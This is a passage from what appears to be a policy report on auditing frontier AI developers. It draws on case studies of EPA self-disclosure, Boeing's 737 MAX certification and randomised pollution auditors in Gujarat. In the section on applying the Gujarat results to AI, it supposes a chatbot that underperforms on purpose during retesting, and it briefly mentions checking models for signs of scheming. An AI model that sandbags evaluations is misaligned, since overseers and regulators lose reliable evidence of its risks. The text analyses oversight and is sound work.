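The most direct remedy is to fine companies more if they have not looked for faults. If the fine were 200 for those that had not looked and 100 for those that had, the expected fine would be 30 in both cases, and Dunmore would investigate as long as the search cost less than 10. But regulators seldom know how hard a company has looked. Pfaff and Sanchirico therefore suggest basing fines on observable signs of a search. A regulator could add a fine for any fault that the company would have repaired had it known, which reverses the usual practice in criminal law, where knowledge makes an offence worse. Or it could fine a company 30 for a fault it discloses and 200 for one the regulator has to find.

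For AI, a legal duty to run specified tests is close to a penalty for ignorance. A regulator can check whether Dunmore ran the biology test and fine the company if it didn't, whatever the result would have been. It is much harder to tell whether the testers were trying, so a company that fears a bad result can run every required test with weak prompts and too little time.

Discounts for disclosure also have a drawback, because companies choose what to disclose. Pfaff and Sanchirico warned that a company might confess to small violations to draw attention away from large ones. The US Environmental Protection Agency had begun offering such a discount in 1995. A company that finds a violation through systematic self-auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it within 60 days can escape the punitive part of the fine, but it still has to give up any money it saved by breaking the rules. The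 policy excludes repeated violations and those that may cause serious harm.

Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared about 3,400 violations disclosed under this policy with violations the agency had found by its ordinary methods. Failures of reporting and record-keeping made up 91.5 per cent of the disclosed violations and 17 per cent of the others. One telephone company, GTE, disclosed 511 failures to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. The fines proposed before any discount were also smaller in the self-disclosed cases, which suggests that those violations were less serious.

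The comparison does not show what happened to the serious violations. Companies may have hidden them, repaired them quietly or never looked for them, and the policy's exclusions would have kept some of them out of the data anyway. A regulator who relied on these disclosures would still have learned very little about pollution, because they were mostly about paperwork.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that incident reporting may work better when the law combines it with safe harbours (protection from some penalties) or other incentives to report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points to European aviation, where the law requires people to report safety incidents but generally does not punish those who do, and removes identifying details. It recommends a similar approach for the incident reports that the EU's AI Act requires. Aviation is an encouraging precedent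 for handling honest mistakes, but a weaker one for handling a developer that skipped a test to launch sooner, because a promise of no punishment would remove the deterrent.

### What internal checks do well

The deterrence formula treats every lapse as a choice, but many are mistakes. A software update might disable an alert without anyone noticing. Fines do little about a fault that nobody knew of, so someone has to find it quickly and repair it. On the invented numbers, Dunmore's staff would find the fault 80 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the independent outsider. The staff could also repair it that afternoon, while the outsider would have to persuade Dunmore to act. An internal check that reported nothing outside the company would have no deterrent effect in this model, but it could still prevent a great deal of harm.

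The Frontier Model Forum, speaking for developers, similarly argues that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it, because internal teams know their systems and how they built them. It also accepts that outsiders who re-run a company's tests often find errors the original team missed, such as a flaw in the scoring or a result that changes when someone rewords the question slightly. If what the outsider misses is unrelated to what the staff miss, the two together would find 88 per cent of Dunmore's faults, but fewer if they use the same tests and tools.

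The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group, opposes mandatory outside audits until there are agreed international standards to audit against. BSA's *Enhancing AI Accountability* favours internal impact assessments, in which a company documents the risks of a system and what it has done about them. Writing them prompts engineers to think about problems while they are still designing the product, and trade secrets stay inside the company. Regulators can ask for the documents if they open an investigation.

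BSA's members would have to pay for the audits it opposes, but its point about standards is sound, and NTIA reached a similar view of the evidence. The last part of the proposal raises the problem that Coors faced. A company that expects a regulator to read its assessment has a reason to write a reassuring one, and without an outside audit, nobody would be in a good position to notice if it did.

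### An internal audit function that reports to the board

A company can make its internal checks more independent without bringing in outsiders by setting up an internal audit team. In corporate governance, "internal audit" refers to a specific function, not to every check by a company's own staff. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) describes a team that is independent of senior management, reports directly to the board of directors, and judges whether the company's risk management works.

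Having internal auditors report to the board is meant to change incentives. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) argues that a board can't oversee executives if everything it knows comes from them, so it needs an independent ally inside the company. If Dunmore's chief executive wants to skip the biology test, an engineer who objects is arguing with the boss, but an internal auditor can take the matter to the directors, who can overrule the chief executive.

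Gomez and colleagues describe the choices a frontier developer would face in building such a team. The team could audit the models, for instance by checking whether the tests for dangerous capabilities are valid. This gives the most direct evidence about danger, but it is expensive, delays releases and goes out of date quickly. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls and incident response, stay current for longer. Audits of governance, such as who approves a release and whether anyone can stop it, are the cheapest but can mislead on their own. In 2017, the credit-reporting company Equifax had documented risk registers and incident policies, but attackers got in through a known weakness it had failed to patch.

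Staffing an internal audit team involves a trade-off between knowledge and credibility. Employees understand the company and can see its secrets safely, but outsiders may dismiss their work as "marking one's own homework". An engineer who joins the team may also have to review controls she helped design. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but it knows less about the company and may be selling it other services. Gomez and colleagues lean towards a mixed arrangement, in which a permanent chief audit executive runs the function and brings in outside specialists as needed, so that the most sensitive material can stay with employees. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) also supports bringing in specialists, because internal auditors may not understand the technical risks.

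Gomez and colleagues propose timing each audit to match the speed of change, much as Brundage and colleagues do for external checks. A focused review after a serious incident could take six to eight weeks. Auditing everything every quarter would take up too much of the time of the engineers whose work the audits are meant to protect.

Like outside auditors, the team would need interviews, incident records and technical access as well as written procedures. Gomez and colleagues want the team to disclose when restricted access has weakened its conclusions.

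An internal auditor who reports only to the board helps most when the executives want something the board does not, and much less when the whole company stands to gain. If skipping the biology test would let Dunmore beat a rival to market while the public bore the risk, the directors may be as tempted as the chief executive. The auditor can then do everything the job requires without stopping the launch. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* therefore treats internal and external audits as complements rather than substitutes.

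### What outside checks cost the company

External checks take money and staff time. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) records a US Chamber of Commerce estimate that an audit costs "hundreds of thousands of dollars", and another group's reply that this is modest compared with the cost of developing a system. BSA worries that small companies can't afford to prepare for an audit and hire an auditor, which is a good reason to exempt them or offer them a lighter check. This concern is a weak argument for exempting frontier developers, which spend vastly more on a single model than an audit costs.

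Preparation can also distort a company's priorities. If Dunmore knows the auditor always examines the biology test, it has a reason to concentrate on that test and neglect risks that nobody will check. Brundage and colleagues want to protect audit criteria against gaming, and would let auditors choose their own measures instead of confirming the ones the company has picked. Audits would then be harder to rehearse for, but honest companies would also find it harder to know in advance what they must do to pass, so some criteria probably have to stay fixed and public.

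Giving more outsiders access increases the risk of a leak. BSA points out that an auditor may need large amounts of personal data and may protect it badly. Frontier developers worry more about theft of the model itself, or of notes that show how to defeat its safeguards. Auditors can reduce some of these risks. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, time-limited access to the private reasoning of two of its models to look for signs of scheming. NTIA relays a suggestion that auditors run specific queries on a company's data without receiving the data itself. Each precaution lowers the risk of a leak, but may also lower d if it hides something the auditor needed to see.

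Legal caution is the hardest drawback to measure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, describes companies that consult lawyers before safety engineers when something goes wrong. The lawyers have an incentive to suppress the findings, because a frank report could become evidence of negligence. The paper reports signs of this in cyber insurance and predicts the same for AI.

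The best arrangement in the table, in which the outside auditor reads the internal team's records, produces an expected penalty of 36 only if staff keep writing down what they find. Once they know who will read their notes, legal caution may lead them to raise problems in conversation and leave them out of the file. If that cuts the auditor's chance of finding a lapse from 0.8 to 0.4, the expected penalty falls back to 18, and Dunmore's own safety work also gets worse.

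By 2000, 21 US states had tried to solve this problem for environmental audits by giving companies a legal privilege to keep the documents out of court. Some also offered immunity for violations that companies found and corrected. The EPA attacked such laws as "secrecy and amnesty" policies and threatened to take regulatory authority away from states that adopted them. For AI, a privilege broad enough to keep outside auditors and regulators from reading the records would encourage staff to be frank but leave Dunmore with little more than an internal check.

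To keep companies' records available to regulators, Pfaff and Sanchirico proposed a lower fine when the regulator's case rests on the company's own documents than when it doesn't. In their example, 70 per cent of the companies that investigate themselves and get caught have left a revealing document, compared with 20 per cent of those caught without having investigated. For a fault that does 30 worth of harm, a fine of 40 with a document and 240 without one makes the expected fine 30 whether or not the company investigated, so writing things down would no longer count against it. To set the two fines, a regulator would need to know roughly how often each kind of company gets caught, and how. Pfaff and Sanchirico thought environmental regulators could learn this by asking industry for evidence to support its complaints. AI regulators have far fewer past cases to learn from and would have to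 start with a guess.

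## Boeing and the 737 MAX: safety certification delegated to the manufacturer

Aviation has long relied on companies' own staff to carry out some mandatory checks. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of a new airliner before it can enter service in the United States, but the law lets the agency delegate much of the inspecting and approving to engineers employed by the manufacturer. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX through this process in March 2017. By March 2019, two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people.

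The fullest account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The staff obtained about 600,000 pages of records, including internal Boeing emails, so the evidence of what the company's internal checkers knew is unusually detailed.

### Whom the delegated engineers work for

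The FAA has delegated some certification work for more than 50 years. It used to appoint individual engineers, each of whom had a regular contact at the agency. In 2005 it set up Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a programme that authorises a whole company. An experienced company can choose its own engineers to act for the FAA, with little involvement from the agency. Boeing had about 1,500 of these engineers, then called "authorized representatives".

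Unlike a company that assesses itself under the EU's AI Act, these engineers had a duty to represent the regulator. But Boeing appointed, paid and supervised them, so their careers depended on the company. Boeing managers and advisers also stood between them and the FAA's specialists. The FAA had wanted this buffer because its specialists were receiving too many enquiries. A panel of international aviation authorities later concluded that it prevented the engineers from raising concerns freely. One engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that people in his role used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, but that this check was "no longer there".

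The FAA could remove a representative who performed badly, but it rarely did. In one case under the older system, the agency refused to renew an engineer's appointment more than three years after it first had concerns about him. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, for all of the company's aircraft.

The FAA intended to delegate the review of well-understood, low-risk designs to manufacturers and to examine new or safety-critical ones itself. On the MAX, it initially delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

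### What happened to the warnings

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down in certain conditions. The software relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down when nothing was wrong, and do it again each time the pilots recovered.

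In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the result in internal documents from 2015 onwards, and four authorised representatives knew about it. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and no rule specifically required them to do so.

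In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. According to their notes, presenting it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". They put the plan to an authorised representative, who approved it. Boeing later told the committee that the team had decided to keep the name MCAS, but the notes show that the name was for internal use. Some documents Boeing gave the FAA did describe MCAS as new, so the plan did not hide the software completely.

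A representative asked in December 2015 whether the failure of a single sensor could trigger MCAS. Boeing still delivered the aircraft with the software dependent on one sensor. In March 2016 the company changed MCAS so that it could activate at lower speeds and move the stabiliser, the tail surface that tilts the nose, by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. Hours after managers approved the change, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot did.

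Three months later, after a test pilot had trouble with repeated activations, a representative questioned whether airline pilots could counteract them. Boeing made minor adjustments and decided there was "No real requirement violation". Nobody passed the concern to the FAA. On both fatal flights, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS repeatedly, more than 20 times on the first.

Boeing staff had decided not to call MCAS a new system, although it was one. The FAA had planned to approve the main safety analyses of MCAS itself, but it delegated one to Boeing in December 2016 and another in January 2017, which left the final review to the company.

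In another case, a representative did have a clear rule to apply. He learned in 2017 that a cockpit alert, which warns pilots when the two angle sensors disagree, did not work on most MAX aircraft. The alert was part of the design the FAA had approved, so every aircraft needed a working one. Boeing kept delivering aircraft without a working alert, and the representative did not tell the FAA.

In the terms of the deterrence model, Boeing's own staff were likely to find these faults but unlikely to report them to anyone who could stop the aircraft. Their dependence on Boeing only partly explains this. Several representatives seem to have thought that they had to report only breaches of a specific rule, so a clearer duty to report safety concerns might have helped even if they had stayed on the company's payroll.

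### How many felt pressure

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its ODA engineers about "undue pressure", and more than 520 took part. Of the respondents, 39 per cent had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Four-fifths of the first group had perceived it in more than one situation. In their comments, engineers mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion from having two roles. The committee got the results from a whistleblower.

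About 200 engineers said in the survey that they had perceived pressure. The survey did not establish how often anyone gave in to it, and those who answered may not be typical of all 1,500. Boeing's chief executive at the time, Dennis Muilenburg, told the committee that 97 per cent of respondents understood how to report undue pressure. This was weak reassurance, because an engineer can know the procedure and still be afraid to use it.

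When Boeing repeated the survey in 2019, 44 per cent reported undue pressure and 37 per cent were concerned about retaliation, according to The Spokesman-Review. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* gives a response rate of 60 per cent, above the 30 to 40 per cent typical for such surveys. Engineers may have been readier to report pressure after two crashes, so the higher figures do not necessarily mean that it had grown. In a later survey, 49 per cent thought interference by managers had eased, 45 per cent saw no change and 6 per cent thought it had worsened.

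The penalties for this kind of pressure were small. In 2015 Boeing paid $12 million, and risked up to $24 million more, to settle 13 FAA enforcement cases, some involving ODA staff who had acted as advocates for the company. Its gross profit in 2018 was nearly $20 billion. Shepardson reported for Reuters that in 2020 the FAA proposed a $1.25 million fine over alleged undue pressure on Boeing staff who did safety work for the agency. The crashes cost Boeing far more than any of these fines, but the prospect of such losses could influence only managers who believed a crash was likely.

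### What the investigators concluded

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed both Boeing and the FAA. It concluded that excessive delegation had weakened the FAA's oversight and that Boeing's representatives could not act independently of the company. It documented four instances in which representatives had failed to represent the FAA's interests, though it accepted that not all of them broke FAA rules. After the first crash, the FAA had drafted a review of MCAS and found no breach of its regulations. The committee took the two crashes of a compliant aircraft within five months as evidence that the regulations were inadequate.

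The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG), which audits the FAA, reached a similar view in 2021. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS and did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of it until after the first crash. It also concluded that the structure of Boeing's ODA did not ensure that ODA staff were "adequately independent".

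### The case for delegation

The FAA has never had enough engineers to do all this work itself. Manufacturers' engineers also know their products better than any regulator could, which is why aviation authorities around the world delegate. But a regulator without enough staff to inspect an aircraft may also have too few to supervise the people who do. One FAA employee compared meetings with Boeing to arriving at "a knife fight with Nerf weapons". In 2015 the inspector general found that the FAA's oversight of delegated companies often turned up minor matters such as paperwork errors.

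Defenders can also point to the safety record. Over the 20 years to 2018, passenger deaths per 100 million passengers on US commercial flights fell by 95 per cent, and US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. Delegation was clearly compatible with very safe flying, but ODA is harder to credit with the improvement because the programme was not fully in force until 2009. The figures also exclude both MAX crashes, which involved Indonesian and Ethiopian airlines.

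A stronger defence is that the FAA's own staff failed too. FAA test pilots knew in 2016 that Boeing had redesigned MCAS, because they had helped test it, but they did not tell the agency's other offices. Boeing says it told the FAA about the redesign many times. FAA managers also overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing on the MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for the 787. In an FAA survey that closed in February 2020, 56 per cent of respondents in the certification service thought external pressure interfered with safety decisions, although only a quarter of the staff surveyed replied.

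A manufacturer can influence even the regulator's own tests. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots responded to an MCAS failure. The FAA ran those tests after the crashes, while deciding whether the MAX could fly again. Taking certification away from Boeing's staff would have removed one conflict of interest, but the FAA would still have needed the expertise and the will to resist the company.

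### Delegation since the 2020 reform

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers still select and pay the engineers who do certification work on the FAA's behalf, but the FAA must now approve each one. Companies may not stop these engineers from speaking directly to the FAA, and supervisors at airliner manufacturers break the law if they interfere with the engineers' work. The act also requires manufacturers to disclose how systems like MCAS work and how they can fail, which closes part of the gap in disclosure requirements that had affected Boeing's representatives.

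The act also created an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture. Its report, published by the FAA in 2024, drew on more than 250 interviews and made 53 recommendations. Some ODA engineers doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. SPEEA (2024), the union that represents Boeing's engineers, alleged that two of them had received damaging performance reviews after resisting pressure from the company. This is one side's account of a labour dispute, but pressure through performance reviews will be hard to prevent with a ban on interference while Boeing remains the employer.

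In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years. That September it proposed $3.1 million in fines for safety violations in 2023 and 2024. According to the FAA, a Boeing employee trying to meet the company's delivery schedule had pressed an ODA engineer to approve a 737 MAX that the engineer had judged non-compliant. The same month, the FAA allowed Boeing to resume issuing final airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with the agency's own inspectors. The Department of Transportation OIG still lists two of its 14 recommendations from 2021 as open. One is to update the rule for adding new technology to existing aircraft models, under which the MAX was certified.

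### The comparison with AI

In 2018 four US manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. Stein and colleagues, in their comparison of auditing regimes, described public bodies as heavily involved in every step of aircraft certification, which fits the FAA's legal authority better than it fits who did the work. They recommend that government institutes audit the most dangerous AI systems directly, as in aviation. A government that copied aviation's actual practice would leave much of the auditing to the developers.

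Brundage and colleagues cite the record of other industries to argue against relying on AI companies to check themselves. They also want waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. Boeing's representatives had a more serious conflict of interest, because they worked for the company while checking its work.

Aviation differs from AI mainly in having settled standards and independent crash investigations. Boeing's staff had detailed rules to check the MAX against, and when the aircraft crashed, investigators used its flight data to identify MCAS as a cause. AI developers' internal checkers have no comparably detailed standards, and no established system of independent investigation would reliably uncover what they missed.

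## Pollution audits in Gujarat: a randomised test of who hires the auditor

Boeing's authorised representatives were checking their own employer's work. Outside auditors avoid that conflict, but they may still depend on the company for their fees. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the outside auditors who checked their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which four economists and the state's regulator changed this arrangement for about half of a group of 473 plants. The plants were assigned at random, so the experiment is the best causal evidence on whether an external auditor's honesty depends on who selects and pays the auditor.

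### A market for favourable reports

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1996, to make up for the perceived failure of GPCB's inspections, the state's High Court required the plants most likely to pollute to commission a yearly audit. An auditor visited the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled its chimney gas and waste water, and sent a report to both the plant and GPCB.

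Pollution auditors' reports in Gujarat were unreliable even though the rules looked strict. Members of the four-person audit teams needed relevant degrees, and each team had to renew its certification every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. GPCB could strike off an auditor for filing an inaccurate report and close a plant for filing none. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission have testified in favour of a rule like the three-year limit, which would make companies change their financial auditors regularly.

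Many auditors charged too little to have been taking all the samples. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost the auditor about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800 at the time), but plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, and people in the trade told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. GPCB distrusted the reports and reviewed them only briefly. Industry then sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished because GPCB did not follow them up.

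### The experiment

The researchers put 233 plants into the new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 to hire and pay their own auditors as before. They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the new system, and the plant had to accept the assignment. They paid these auditors from a central pool raised for the study, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, which covered the average cost of the work and left a small margin.

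Staff from independent engineering colleges also made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the original reading. Auditors knew the odds of these repeat measurements, called back-checks, but not where the next one would take place. The colleges never audited plants of this class, so they did not compete with the auditors for business.

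In the second year, the researchers tied auditors' pay to accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of that year, the colleges also measured pollution at a sample of the plants that still hired their own auditors, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports with independent measurements under both systems. About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed pollution at plants in both groups.

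### What the auditors reported

Auditors hired by the plants reported that 93 per cent of plants met the legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre for fine particles in chimney gas. The back-checks found that 59 per cent of plants exceeded it. In the auditors' reports, 73 per cent of readings fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent in the back-checks. Some of the plants that auditors reported as just inside the limit were far below it, apparently because auditors saved money by writing down an acceptable number instead of taking a sample.

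The pattern held across the eight pollutants in the comparison. The table uses the article's estimates.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the back-check | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference (false reports of compliance) | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

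The new system therefore removed about 80 per cent of the false reports of compliance. Assigned auditors still reported 39 per cent of their particle readings as just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent of back-check readings.

In a 2012 working paper, an earlier version of the article with the same title, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues reported the same fall of 23 percentage points from a base of 29. They concluded that the new system "essentially eliminates" the bias, which is more optimistic than their conclusion in the published article.

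Some firms worked under both systems at once (9 of 42 firms in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second), so the researchers could compare each of these firms with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the researchers had assigned and paid it than when the plant had. This difference is no smaller than the 15 points found across all firms, so the result is not explained by better auditors volunteering for the new system because it paid more.

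This comparison is weaker when limited to readings with a matching back-check, because there are far fewer of them. The same firms still appear more accurate under the new system, but the improvement is somewhat smaller and could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

### What the plants did

Plants with assigned auditors also polluted less. Their average reading was 0.211 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than that of the other plants. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic pollution in water, a drop of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. But the average back-check reading for this pollutant was 191 at plants whose waste water received no further treatment elsewhere, so a plant could cut its pollution substantially and still exceed the limit. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage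 points, which may be due to chance.

Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest fifth or so of readings, and mostly from water rather than air. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how GPCB punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where its inspectors found a plant at up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases above ten times the limit. In the deterrence model's terms, assigned auditors raised r, the chance of an honest report, for every plant, but only the worst polluters were likely to face a heavy sanction.

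The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the change in the reports. The 2012 paper put the fall at 0.165 standard deviations. The published estimate partly reflects a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it drops to 0.114 if the top 1 per cent of readings are capped. The researchers think those readings were genuine, because the plants had long records of violations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the study, puts the fall in emissions at 28 per cent.

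A tentative calculation put the new system's costs at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. The researchers warn that these estimates are far from definitive, partly because the figures include what plants spent on pollution-control equipment but not the cost of running it.

### Keeping a client or risking disbarment

Why would a certified professional invent a reading and risk losing the certificate? Duflo and colleagues' working paper answers with a model of the bargain between plant and auditor. An auditor with a reputation for leniency attracts more business, but one whom the regulator catches lying loses all future business. To buy a false report, a plant has to pay the auditor at least this much on top of the normal fee:

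q × V − ΔV

Here q is the chance that the regulator learns the truth, V is the value of a lenient auditor's future business, and ΔV is how much V exceeds the value of an honest auditor's future business.

As an invented example, suppose future business is worth 120 to a lenient auditor and 100 to an honest one, so that ΔV is 20. If the regulator discovers the truth 5 per cent of the time, the formula gives 6 − 20, or −14. The auditor would write a false report for 14 less than the normal fee, because the value of a reputation for leniency outweighs the expected loss from being caught. If the regulator discovers the truth half the time, the plant has to pay 40 more than the normal fee.

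The plant then chooses the cheapest of three options: clean up, buy a false report, or accept an honest report and pay the fine. If the fine is 30 and a false report costs 40 extra, no plant buys one. Plants that can clean up for less than 30 do so, and the rest pay the fine. This fits what happened in Gujarat, where reports became much more truthful while many plants kept breaking the limits.

Under the new system, back-checks raise q, and a bonus for accuracy gives the auditor more to lose by lying. A flat fee from a central pool stops the plant from openly paying more for a good report. Without that extra payment, the auditor's only gain from lying is future business, and with these numbers lying becomes unprofitable once q passes about 17 per cent (20 divided by 120). Random assignment can reduce ΔV, because leniency wins no customers if plants don't choose their auditors. If ΔV fell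 to zero, even a small chance of exposure would be enough to deter lying. A plant could still offer a bribe, but it would have to cover the auditor's whole risk.

The pattern of false reports suggests that auditors were serving their clients as well as saving themselves work. They gave the most false clearances for the pollutants that GPCB cited most often. They also understated water pollution by more than air pollution. Auditors who only wanted to avoid effort would have understated air pollution more, because air samples take more time and money to collect.

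People who defend letting auditees pay their auditors often argue that auditors need a reputation for accuracy. The results in Gujarat gave this argument some support. Among plants that hired their own auditors, an audit firm whose accuracy was one standard deviation higher could charge 14,630 rupees more per audit. Some plants evidently wanted a reliable auditor, but too few to make auditors generally report accurately.

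### Which part of the package worked

Every plant in the new system received the whole package, so the experiment does not show how much each part contributed. The sample was too small to test the parts separately. Duflo and colleagues also expect the parts to depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still fabricate readings. An auditor who faced back-checks would still gain from a reputation for leniency if assignment were not random. Random assignment, in turn, would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of the work. A legislature therefore could not cite Gujarat as proof that central payment alone would work.

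Of the reform's parts, the accuracy bonus has the best evidence for a separate effect, because it began a year after the others. Reported pollution at the plants with assigned auditors had been declining, but it jumped by 0.257 standard deviations, relative to that trend, when the bonus started. The other plants' reports showed no such jump. However, every assigned auditor became eligible for the bonus at the same time, so some other change that year could have caused the jump. Another result in the working paper conflicts with this evidence. In the second year, the share of readings that assigned auditors reported as compliant rose by 7 percentage points relative to its trend, although more honest reporting should have lowered it. The researchers attribute this to the crude estimate of the trend they had to use, which may be right, but the evidence for the bonus is suggestive at best.

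Some evidence hints that back-checks also had a separate effect. When the colleges started measuring at plants that hired their own auditors, audit firms that had just had a reading back-checked became more accurate at those plants, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation. The new fee was 21,000 rupees above the old average, but doing the work properly cost an estimated 26,000 rupees more than taking no samples.

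The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that back-checkers might in time start colluding with auditors. The new system made no clear difference to the share of plants that avoided audits altogether. About 30 per cent filed no report each year. Some claimed to be exempt, and others risked closure, which the law allowed GPCB to order.

GPCB was persuaded to change its rules. It adopted random assignment of auditors and re-checking of their work on 23 January 2015, according to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes and helped pay for this one. 3ie also reports, in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, that GPCB took up the recommendation to fix auditors' fees in advance.

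### What more inspections changed

A regulator could instead leave the audit system unchanged and send its own inspectors more often. The same team tested this in a second experiment alongside the first. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that doubling the rate of inspection increased compliance only slightly.

J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* describes a sample of 960 plants, 481 of which received extra inspections. Each of the 481 was due a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter. The project hired recently retired GPCB staff to help, and inspections rose from about two a year to four, according to the researchers' 2013 report to their funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*. GPCB cited more of these plants for violations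 and threatened more of them with closure. In that early analysis, pollution fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from no change.

The researchers at first suspected that too many steps separated an inspection from the threat of a sanction. Their later explanation is that the extra inspections went to plants at random, and so found fewer extreme violators than GPCB's own choices would have. When GPCB chose where to go, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections GPCB targets itself cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. They based this estimate on simulations drawn from the experiment, since they did not run a trial of extra targeted inspections. GPCB also had poor information about how much each plant polluted, and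 the researchers conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

Random selection helped when used to assign auditors to plants, but did much less good when used to choose which plants to inspect. Random assignment breaks auditors' dependence on their clients, but choosing inspection targets at random ignores what the regulator knows about who is likely to be breaking the rules. A law on AI audits could assign auditors at random and still let the regulator decide which developers need the closest attention. J-PAL notes, however, that officials may use such discretion for their own ends.

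### How far the results apply to AI

Duflo and colleagues believe that every market for third-party audits has the same conflict of interest. In every such market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. But they caution that their results may not hold in other industries, and AI differs from pollution in ways that matter for each remedy.

Back-checks worked in Gujarat because two people sampling the same chimney should have got similar readings, and the law set a limit on those readings. Parts of an AI audit are similar. If Dunmore keeps a copy of the chatbot it released, a second team can ask it the same biology questions months later and compare the scores. In one respect this works better than a pollution back-check, because a stored model does not change, while a factory's emissions can change in the ten days before the back-checker arrives. The second team would need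 the same settings and scoring rules, several runs to average out variation in the chatbot's answers, and some assurance that Dunmore had not swapped the stored copy for a safer one.

Other findings depend on an auditor's judgement rather than a meter reading, such as whether Dunmore's safety policy is adequate or whether its engineers feel free to object to a launch. Two honest auditors could disagree, so a back-check that contradicted the first audit would not show that anyone had lied. Paying auditors to match the back-check would then reward them for guessing their colleagues' conclusions. There is often no legal limit either. GPCB's auditors shaded their numbers to fall just below a limit set by law, whereas Dunmore sets its own limits.

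Repeating a test also exposes only some kinds of dishonesty. Gujarat's auditors cheated crudely, by making up readings. An AI auditor who wanted to keep Dunmore's business could run a real test but leave out the hardest questions, and a second team that asked the same questions would confirm the inflated score. If the chatbot had underperformed on purpose, it might do so again when retested. A useful back-check of an AI evaluation would have to let the second team choose some of its own questions, even though its results would be harder to compare with the auditor's.

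Assigning auditors to AI companies is also difficult because there are few frontier developers and an auditor needs time to understand each one. Gujarat, by contrast, had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of fairly similar plants. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for complex clients, and mention five years in the working paper. A long assignment need not make the auditor dependent on the client if the client has no say in what the auditor does next.

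The plants that cleaned up had good reason to fear GPCB, which had cut off the utilities of about one in ten plants in the year before the experiment. Few public bodies that evaluate AI could punish Dunmore like that, so a more truthful report might not change what Dunmore does.

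## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

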